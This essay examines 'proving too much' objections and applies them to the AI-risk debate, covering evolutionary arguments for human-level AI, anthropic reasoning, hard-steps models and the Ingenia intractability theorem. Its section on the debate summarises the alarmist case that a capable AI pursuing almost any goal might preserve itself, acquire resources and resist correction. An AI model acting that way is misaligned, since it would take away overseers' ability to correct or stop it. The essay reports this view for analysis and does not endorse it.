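# When arguments about AI risk prove too much

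## What it means for an argument to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Valid reasoning from true premises never leads to a false conclusion, so such an argument must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. This objection is old in philosophy and theology, and both sides of the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it. The *target argument* is the one being tested. The *parallel argument* has the same form but a different subject, and its conclusion is false or at least implausible. The objection fails if there is a *relevant difference* between the two, meaning a feature that the target argument depends on and the parallel case lacks.

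The classic example concerns the proof of God's existence that Anselm of Canterbury set out in his *Proslogion* in 1078. Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, soon replied on behalf of the biblical fool who says there is no God. Anselm had described God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived (G in the table below). Gaunilo described a lost island more excellent than every other land (L, for the greatest conceivable island). The steps in the table follow, in shortened form, the modern reconstruction in Graham Oppy's essay *Ontological Arguments*.

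| Step | Anselm's argument | Gaunilo's parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who hear G described understand the description. | People who hear L described understand the description. |
| 2 | Whatever people understand exists in their understanding. | The same premise. |
| 3 | So G exists in the understanding. | So L exists in the understanding. |
| 4 | If G existed only there, people could still conceive of it as real. | If L existed only there, people could still conceive of it as real. |
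| 5 | G is greater if real than if it exists only in the understanding. | L is greater if real than if it exists only in the understanding. |
| 6 | So if G existed only in the understanding, people could conceive of something greater than G. | So if L existed only in the understanding, people could conceive of an island greater than L. |
| 7 | Nobody can conceive of anything greater than G. | Nobody can conceive of an island greater than L. |
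| 8 | So G does not exist only in the understanding. | So L does not exist only in the understanding. |
| 9 | So G exists in reality. | So L exists in reality. |

Gaunilo's perfect island does not exist. He wrote that if someone offered him this proof of it, he would think the man was joking, or else not know which of them was the greater fool. Since the two arguments have matching steps, anyone who wants to keep Anselm's proof has to find a row where his premise on the left is true and the matching island premise on the right is false. Oppy checks each premise and finds no such row.

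Anselm thought there was a relevant difference between the lost island and the greatest conceivable being. In his reply, preserved in the collection Gaunilo and Anselm, *In Behalf of the Fool*, he promised to find the island and hand it over if anyone could apply his reasoning to anything except the greatest conceivable being. He argued that anything with parts, a beginning or an end can be thought not to exist, but that the greatest conceivable being cannot. This may be true, but none of the nine steps uses it. A difference blocks the charge of proving too much only if the target argument depends on it, so Anselm was in effect offering a new proof.

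Alvin Plantinga, a twentieth-century philosopher of religion, proposed another difference between God and an island. He argued that knowledge has a maximum, knowing everything, but an island can always have more palm trees, so "greatest conceivable island" makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* answers that palm trees eventually overcrowd an island, and that a critic can in any case replace the island with something that has a clear maximum, such as a test score. Gaunilo's charge therefore seems to stand, but Oppy observes that even people who think Anselm's proof plainly fails do not agree on which step is at fault.

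### Three readings of the charge

Nineteenth-century handbooks of logic and rhetoric treated the charge that an argument proves too much as simple. One from 1879 repeats the adage "he that proves too much, proves nothing." In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi found that little had been written on the subject since, and argued that the charge can mean three different things, depending on what the critic is willing to grant.

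A critic who grants that the argument is valid is claiming that one of its premises is false. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave an example in his 2013 Slate Star Codex post *Proving Too Much*. Someone argues that you cannot be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove God's existence. By the same reasoning, you cannot disbelieve in Bigfoot. Both arguments rely on the unstated premise that you cannot disbelieve in something unless you can disprove it, so that premise must be false.

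A critic who grants the argument's premises is saying that its form is invalid. For example, someone might argue that Rex is a dog because every dog is a mammal and Rex is a mammal. The same argument about a cat called Tibbles has true premises and a false conclusion, so the form is invalid, even though Rex may well be a dog.

Mizrahi's remaining reading is milder. The premises may lend the conclusion some support, but the parallel shows that the support is inconclusive. A commenter on Alexander's essay imagined a father who says that his daughter's boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She replies that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her reply shows that a criminal record doesn't prove the boyfriend is a bad influence, though it might still be evidence that he is.

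Mizrahi urges critics to work out which of these they mean. The defender's response depends on it. Someone accused of a false premise can look for a better one, and someone accused of an invalid form can supply the missing link. The father can agree that his evidence is inconclusive and still worry about the boyfriend.

### The test and its verdicts

The procedure for applying the charge has five steps.

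1. Write out the premises of the target argument, including the unstated ones.
2. Change the subject, keeping every premise as well supported as it was before. Some premises are rules of reasoning, such as the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The parallel must then apply the rule in a similar state of knowledge.
3. Check that the new conclusion is false, on grounds that owe nothing to the dispute. Humans often serve here, since human brains already do some of what sceptics call impossible for machines.
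4. Find the step that fails.
5. Repair the argument if possible, and ask what the repaired version still shows.

Critics most often go wrong at the second step. *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example. A writer had argued that sparing infinitely many shrimp from torture matters more than saving one person, because there is some chance, however small, that shrimp can suffer, and suffering adds up across individuals. A commenter answered that the same reasoning works for electrons. But the argument also relies on the premise that torture is more likely to cause pain than pleasure. This is true for an animal with a nervous system, but nobody has any reason to believe it about an electron.

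The post also objects more generally that any valid argument has countless parallels with false conclusions, because one can always substitute false premises. If one such parallel were enough to refute an argument, every valid argument would be refuted. This is correct, which is why the parallel's premises need to be as well supported as the original's.

A test can end in one of four verdicts:

- **Refuted:** the reasoning fails and no repair gives it back any force. The argument that Rex must be a dog because he is a mammal fails in this way as a proof.
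- **Narrowed:** the argument fails as stated, but a weaker claim survives. The case against atheism narrows to the claim that nobody should be *certain* that there is no God.
- **Weakened:** the premises support the original conclusion, but less strongly than the arguer claimed.
- **Untouched:** the charge fails, usually because of a relevant difference. The electrons leave the argument about shrimp untouched, though it may have other faults. The premise that suffering simply adds up is an obvious place to look.

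### Arguments that claim only probability

Many arguments about AI conclude only that something is likely, and a single counterexample does not refute such a claim. To use invented figures for the father's argument, suppose that 5 in 100 young men are bad influences, but 50 in 100 of those with criminal records are. Learning that a young man has a record then raises the probability that he is a bad influence from 5% to 50%, so the record does support the father's conclusion. King is an exception, but the figures already allow for 50 exceptions in every 100 young men with records.

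Now suppose the father had put the probability at 90%, and a survey of 100 men with records finds that only 20 are bad influences. His argument is weaker than he thought, but a man with a record is still four times as likely as average to be a bad influence. If the survey had found only 5, a record would be no evidence of bad influence, because 5% is the average rate.

How much a single case counts as evidence depends on how the critic found it. Suppose the father estimates that 90% of men with records are bad influences, a rival estimate is 20%, and a man drawn at random from this group turns out to be a good influence. The chance of that was 10% on the father's estimate and 80% on the rival one, so this case favours the rival estimate by 8 to 1. But the daughter chose King because he was an exception, and there are plenty of exceptions on either estimate, so her example should hardly change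 anyone's mind. Critics usually choose their parallels in the same way, because the conclusion fails there, which makes the parallels much weaker objections to an argument that claims only that its conclusion is probable.

### Three ways to answer

Naming a relevant difference is the most direct answer, and Anselm's attempt shows how it can miss.

A defender can also accept the parallel conclusion. *Modus ponens* is the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", and *modus tollens* is the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Both are valid, so a person who sees that A leads to a strange B may either believe B or give up A. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects examples of this choice.

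The third step of the test requires a conclusion known to be false, not merely one that sounds odd. Two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom the essay quotes, show the difference. In the first, we assume that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution that is a fraction. Then x² = 2 has a solution p/q, which gives p² = 2q². The left side contains the factor 2 an even number of times and the right side an odd number of times, so some whole number is both even and odd. This is a contradiction, so mathematicians reject the assumption. In the second, we assume that every polynomial equation has *some* solution. Then x² = −1 has a solution that is not positive, negative or zero. Mathematicians accepted this number, which they called *i*, since it conflicts only with the expectation that all numbers lie on a line.

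Someone who defends an argument by accepting the parallel must also accept its consequences. Alexander notes that Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet, also supports "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening something astronomically large. A defender of the wager may accept both arguments, but would then have to pay the mugger. Branwen warns that the general habit of holding on to a belief and rejecting whatever contradicts it can become "a license for fanaticism".

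The remaining answer is to retreat to a weaker claim, which then needs testing too. Plantinga argued that if it is even *possible* that there is a supremely great being, one whose greatness includes existing necessarily, then there is one. The parallel argument starts from the premise that there is possibly no such being, and concludes that there is none. The premises look about equally plausible, so neither argument should change anyone's mind. Plantinga conceded that his argument perhaps did not establish its conclusion, and claimed only that it showed belief to be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who doubt that the belief is rational will, for the same reasons, doubt that it is rational to accept the premise, so the weaker claim does no better than the original.

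### What a successful charge establishes

Gaunilo believed in God, and Anselm addressed his reply to him as a Catholic speaking for the fool. Gaunilo's island objection challenges one proof of God's existence without arguing that God doesn't exist. The philosopher Gary Drescher, quoted by Branwen, distinguishes *invalidating* an argument, which removes a reason to believe its conclusion, from *countering* it, which means giving an argument for the opposite conclusion. *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations* (Walton 2009) discusses a similar pair of terms, undercutting and rebutting defeaters. Showing that an argument for AI catastrophe proves too much would not show that AI is safe, and catastrophe is not likely just because an argument against it is bad.

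Alexander likes the tactic mainly because it is quick. A debater, he writes, needs only an argument that the opponent cannot disprove in the time available, and a parallel case gives the opponent a fast reply. His example is an argument against abortion that Alasdair MacIntyre presents in *After Virtue* but does not endorse: I cannot will that my mother had aborted me, so by the Golden Rule I cannot grant mothers in general a right to abortion. Answering that directly would require working out what it means to will something and what people owe to those who do not yet exist. Alexander says it took him five seconds to think instead of a person conceived through rape, who cannot will that the police had prevented the crime, though the police obviously should prevent such crimes.

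His readers were less sure. One replied that an abortion destroys the child as such, whereas the circumstances of a conception affect only incidentally whether someone exists. Another answered that this assumes the fetus already has the moral status of a person, which was the point in dispute. The five-second tactic had therefore led back to the hard questions. Others objected that the tactic shows that an argument is flawed but not where, or that an opponent can accept the supposedly absurd conclusion. One found it uncharitable because it embarrasses people for loose wording, and when they reply with a subtle distinction, an audience takes it for an excuse.

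The most serious complaint was that every charge of proving too much rests on an analogy, which may be as disputable as the original question. Alexander granted that one can always attack the analogy, but replied that it is often much clearer than the original point. His reply seems right for the Bigfoot case, where he had changed only one word. Comparisons between AI systems and brains, species or companies change much more than that, so most of the argument has to go into defending the analogy.

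### The debate over AI risk

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) outlines the main case for alarm. According to this case, people find it hard to specify what they want from an AI system. Almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, so a system much more capable than humans might resist correction and succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have all warned of human extinction. Sceptics include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Some sceptics think the danger is speculative and a distraction from present harms, while others expect people to step in well before a catastrophe.

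Much of the dispute depends on how developers make these systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by *gradient descent*. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect that error, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats the process. Developers first train language models this way to predict the next piece of a text, then train them further, for instance on people's ratings of their answers. Nobody programs the resulting abilities or goals by hand. Many different parameter settings would fit the same examples, and a training method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to arrive at some of them rather than others.

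## Does the existence of humans show that human-level AI can be built?

Natural selection has no plan and no understanding of what it makes, yet it produced human brains. Several writers have inferred that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce human-level intelligence too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight, where birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument numbered premises:

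1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, judged by its behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban.

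Chalmers lists several ways to resist premise 2. Evolution may have needed supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes premise 2 more plausible, but anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck will now reject premise 1, because they will deny that evolution worked nonmiraculously.

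### Counterexamples and analogies

In premise 1 of his argument, Chalmers uses humans as a counterexample to the claim that blind physical processes cannot produce intelligence. He uses them again in premise 2, which depends on an analogy between evolution and engineering.

A counterexample refutes a general claim by being an exception to it. Birds refute the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly, even though they have feathers and aircraft don't. An analogy carries a conclusion from one case to another, so it holds only as far as the same causes operate in both. Air flowing over a wing lifts both birds and aircraft, but it would be wrong to infer that aircraft must flap their wings, because an engine can provide the thrust. Writers on AI risk also argue by analogy when they use evolution as a clue to the goals that AI systems will acquire.

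Claims of impossibility in this debate usually say that no system with a certain obstacle can do a certain thing, or that no system can come to do it by a certain method. "No A is B" is false only if something is both A and B. Humans therefore refute such a claim only if they meet these conditions:

1. **Ability:** humans do the thing, in the sense that the argument uses.
2. **Obstacle:** the stated obstacle applies to humans.
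3. **Method:** if the claim concerns a method, humans came to do the thing by that method.

Suppose someone claims that "no system that has met only finitely many sentences can produce a correct sentence that it has never met." Children are a counterexample, because they have heard only finitely many sentences and still produce correct ones that they have never met. The claim does not specify a method, so it applies to children however they do this.

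Humans are not a counterexample to the claim "No system trained only on written text can learn to catch a ball." People learn to catch balls by reaching for them and missing, so the method condition fails. The claim may well be false, but refuting it would take a text-trained system that can catch a ball. A child who learned to catch would refute only the broader claim that *nothing* can learn to catch a ball.

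Natural selection shaped the human species over millions of years, and each person then learns over a lifetime. To apply the method condition, a critic who offers humans as a counterexample has to say which of these two stages matches the method in dispute. This will matter for a theorem about machines that learn human behaviour from examples.

The ability condition fails if "human-level" means matching the best human at every task, because no human can do that. The obstacle condition fails when someone thinks that brains have something computers lack. The mathematician Roger Penrose, for example, argues that no computation can emulate human thought, because the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes. Pointing to humans doesn't refute Penrose, because he denies that the obstacle applies to them. A better reply, from Chalmers, is that if the brain does use such processes, engineers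 could build a machine that uses them too.

### Would we be here anyway?

Even if humans prove that evolution *can* produce intelligence, they may tell us little about how hard it was. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split Chalmers's premise 2 into three smaller steps:

- If evolution produced human intelligence, this was not hard for evolution.
- If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
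- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

They grant the last step and say that the middle one needs a separate reason for optimism about engineers. They mainly object to the step from "evolution did it" to "it was not hard". Suppose that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Any civilisation that arose would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors. Taken as a proof, the step proves too much, because that civilisation's philosophers could use it to argue from the same true premise to the false conclusion that evolving intelligence is not hard.

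Human intelligence differs from Moravec's example of birds because nobody could have wondered about intelligence on a planet where it had not evolved. People could have wondered about flight whether or not anything on Earth flew, so finding that birds fly is ordinary evidence.

### An easy world and a hard world

Suppose the universe contains a million planets with life. In the easy world, intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 of them, which gives 100,000 civilisations. In the hard world, it evolves on 1 in 100,000, which gives about 10. Suppose also that all civilisations are the same size and that, before considering our own existence, we think the two worlds equally likely.

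If a probe landed on a randomly chosen planet with life, the chance of finding a civilisation there would be 1 in 10 in the easy world and 1 in 100,000 in the hard one, so finding one would favour the easy world by 10,000 to 1. But Earth is not a randomly chosen planet, and philosophers disagree about how to account for that.

According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. In both worlds, all of these beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

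Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. The easy world has 10,000 times as many observers as the hard world, so your existence raises the odds of the easy world over the hard one by a factor of 10,000.

Another rule is Full Indexical Conditioning, which the statistician Radford Neal named and briefly mentioned in 2006. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) develops it and applies it to the abundance of life in the universe. The evidence is that someone with exactly your memories exists, and that you are this person rather than some other observer. The probability of the first part rises in proportion to the number of observers and the probability of the second falls in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel, leaving only the probability that there are any observers. With *N*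 planets and a chance *p* of observers on each, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. It is practically 100% in the easy world and more than 99.99% in the hard one, so our existence hardly favours either.

| Rule | Odds, easy to hard | Probability of the easy world |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Earth as a randomly chosen planet | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |
| SSA | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SIA | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |
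| Full Indexical Conditioning | about 1 to 1 | about 50% |

Under the rule that Brewer and colleagues defend, our existence does count as evidence against worlds that would probably be empty. If each planet in the hard world had a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a civilisation, the probability of there being any civilisation in that world would be about 1%, and the easy world would be 100 times as likely as the hard one.

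SIA gives the evolutionary argument the most support. Shulman and Bostrom describe a hard world in which intelligence has a 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> chance of evolving. Someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one. This is a problem for SIA, because it seems wrong that a person could learn so much about biology without examining any biological evidence. Even SIA does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, and earlier civilisations might have colonised the galaxy before humans could evolve.

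Whitmire (2025), however, argues in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* that we can treat Earth as a typical planet, though the paper is about the origin of life rather than intelligence. Whitmire says we should ask how probable the evidence was before it came about, and uses your own conception as an example. Suppose your parents had an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If they were equally likely beforehand to use contraception or not, your existence makes it 99% likely that they didn't.

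This seems right, but some couples use contraception and others don't, so we could confirm the answer by surveying their children. We can't do the same for the easy and hard worlds, because only one of them is real and everyone in it comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. Whitmire also offers a version in which conception is either easy or hard for couples in general, but that version assumes the rule in dispute.

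### What octopuses and crows add

Someone who accepts SSA can still use other animals as evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but it need not have evolved in other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Observers don't need echolocation to exist, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

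The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which also use tools, split from our lineage about 100 million years ago. Evolution therefore probably did not need astronomical luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

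Shulman's slides for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, list three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's may be the hard one. Or our wormlike ancestor may, by great luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Something like this happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but all use opsins, proteins that the lineages' common ancestor already had.

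Humans might be the only species at the human level even if the last step was easy, because they took over the niche of the dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions. The absence of other such species is therefore a less serious objection than the possibility that clever animals rely on mechanisms that do not scale up. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but their methods don't transfer easily to other tasks.

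### The debate over hard steps

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although the timescales of biological evolution and nuclear physics have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time. On this model, evolution had to pass a few *hard steps*, each with an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable.

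The economist Robin Hanson compares these steps to locks. A burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the three hardest locks take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. They take about equally long because a burglar who was stuck on any of them for much longer would have run out of time. The time left over tends to be about as long as the time spent on one of these three locks.

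The habitable time Earth has left therefore limits the number of hard steps. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>, so of all the planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, a fraction (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup> succeed by time *t*. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With hundreds of steps, almost none would have. The model also implies that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

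*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, defends the possibility that there were no hard steps at all. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from doing so.

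The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how evidence that an evolutionary step happened more than once can disappear. Its ancestors acquired the machinery of photosynthesis 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly think this step had happened only once.

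Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow build-up of oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago. Earth has therefore been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have refuted it.

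Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He grants that any single step may have waited for the right environment. But the gaps between the steps are roughly equal, and about as long as the time Earth has left. Carter's model predicts this, while it looks like a coincidence if the steps were only waiting for the right environment. Hanson adds that the universe appears to have no civilisations visible from far away, so some step towards one must be extremely improbable, whether it lies in our past or our future.

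The spacing of the events seems to me fairly weak evidence against Mills and colleagues, since there are only five and the gaps between them differ by a factor of two to three. The empty universe is harder to explain away, but the improbable step could be the spread of a civilisation through space, in which case the emptiness would not be evidence of how hard it is to evolve a brain.

The implications for AI depend on where any hard steps in evolution lie. If complex cells were a hard step, aliens would be rare, but engineers don't need to invent the cell to build a computer. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the genetic code and symbolic language were both hard steps, because a code is useless without an interpreter, which in turn depends on the code. Even if they are right about language, AI developers may not have to repeat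 that step, because they train language models on text by people who already have a language.

### Repeating evolution, or copying its result

One way to build AI would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate of what this would cost. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and they multiply by ten to cover other animals. They then suppose that the computer gets through a billion years of evolution in one year. Depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is, they arrive at 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. (The bottom of the range looks too low: even at one operation per second for each neuron, their figures multiply out to 10<sup>34</sup>.)

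The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would have reached only about 10<sup>31</sup>. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, for example by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in many, repeating the process would take far more computation.

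These figures are not a minimum for other methods. Gradient descent, for instance, calculates which way to adjust each parameter, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance.

In his 2012 reply to Shulman and Bostrom, Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to SIA and agreed that octopuses are evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. But he thought the doubts about luck and complexity were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. The argument is therefore *weakened*. The existence of humans still shows that blind processes can produce intelligence, but it supports the prediction that engineers will soon do the same less strongly than Chalmers first suggested.

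Chalmers preferred to rely on brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely within centuries, and that a close enough simulation would be an AI. One can dispute each premise, but the selection effect does not weaken them. Even if brains like ours evolve on only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets, copying a brain does not require repeating the luck that produced it.

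## Proofs that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence

AI companies train programs on data, much of it a record of what people have said and done, rather than copying brains or rerunning evolution. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that nobody can reach human-level intelligence by training on data in a realistic amount of time. They accept that the human mind is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist, but in their view the difficulty is finding it. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who attempts the task under ideal conditions.

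The philosopher J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose each made an older, more radical argument that no such program exists, because human mathematicians can see truths that no program can prove.

### What Dr. Ingenia has to learn

Ingenia's data come from a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of a situation, *s*, and something a person might do in it, *b*. For example, *s* could be a stranger saying "thank you" and *b* the reply "you're welcome". Ingenia can draw as many pairs as time allows, and more probable pairs come up more often. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

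The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to use these samples to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, that meets this condition:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The left side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| is the probability that a random pick from *B* would be human-like, and *ε*(*n*) is an extra margin, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin must be *non-negligible*, which means that for some fixed *d* it is at least 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* once *n* is large. Ingenia's method only has to succeed with a non-negligible probability, *δ*(*n*).

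Suppose that *n* is 100, that *d* is 1, and that 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation. A behaviour picked at random is then human-like 25% of the time. Ingenia's program has to produce human-like behaviour only 26% of the time, and the method has to produce such a program in only one attempt out of 100.

According to the theorem, even this problem is *intractable*. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. For an input of size 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second. If the algorithm needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps instead, the same computer will take about 40 trillion years.

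### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues use a *reduction*. They show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be hard. It concerns a distribution over pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver can draw samples, and knows that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
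- **Chance:** no program of length at most *k* is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−*c*</sup></sup>, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

If *c* is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, the second term is less than 10<sup>−30</sup>, so in the Chance case a program can do almost no better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves any NP-hard problem, although nobody has proved this.

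The reduction has six steps:

1. Assume that some method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each string *x* as a situation and each bit *y* as the behaviour in it, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run M on samples from this distribution to get a program *A*.
4. Test *A* on new samples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
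6. If the best program is clearly right more than half the time, answer "Perfect". Otherwise answer "Chance".

In the Perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has a non-negligible probability of finding one that beats a coin. If that probability is 1%, the chance that at least one of 500 runs succeeds is above 99%. In the Chance case no program beats a coin, so there is none for M to find. Running M repeatedly therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. That problem is intractable, so M cannot exist.

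"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will almost certainly be a "decoy", which may seem human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. The paper extends this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations.

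### Dark and bright pictures

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He replaced the situation *s* with a photograph and the human behaviour *b* with the photograph's label. The proof uses no facts about people, so its steps stay the same and would show that no efficient method can learn to label these photographs. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

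Guerzhoy admits a remote possibility that the network succeeded at an intractable task. An intractable problem may still be solvable when *n* is small, because intractability describes how quickly the required computation grows with *n*. He therefore adds an example that is certainly tractable, in which a learner must tell pictures with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. The learner only has to average the pixel values and find the threshold, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the picture, yet the proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

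The mistake lies between steps 1 and 3. For the theorem to apply to human-level AI, step 1 may assume only that M works on the distribution of human behaviour. But step 3 runs M on an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem, where M can fail without contradicting that assumption. If step 1 instead assumes that M works on *every* distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn all of them. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The paper uses the same letter for both distributions, which makes the switch easy to miss.

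The theorem sets no lower limit on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues had argued that real engineers face a harder task than Ingenia, who has perfect data, a free choice of method and a very low standard to meet. But Ingenia's method must be able to learn any distribution, which is harder than learning only human behaviour.

Guerzhoy compares this with the standard logic problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. The general problem is NP-hard, but formulas with at most two variables per clause are easy, so a particular formula isn't necessarily hard just because the general problem is. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern "fully general solutions".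 This is too sweeping, because some tasks, such as breaking a good cipher, appear to be hard in nearly every case, not only the worst. Van Rooij and colleagues would need evidence that learning human behaviour is a task of this kind.

### Why anything can be learned

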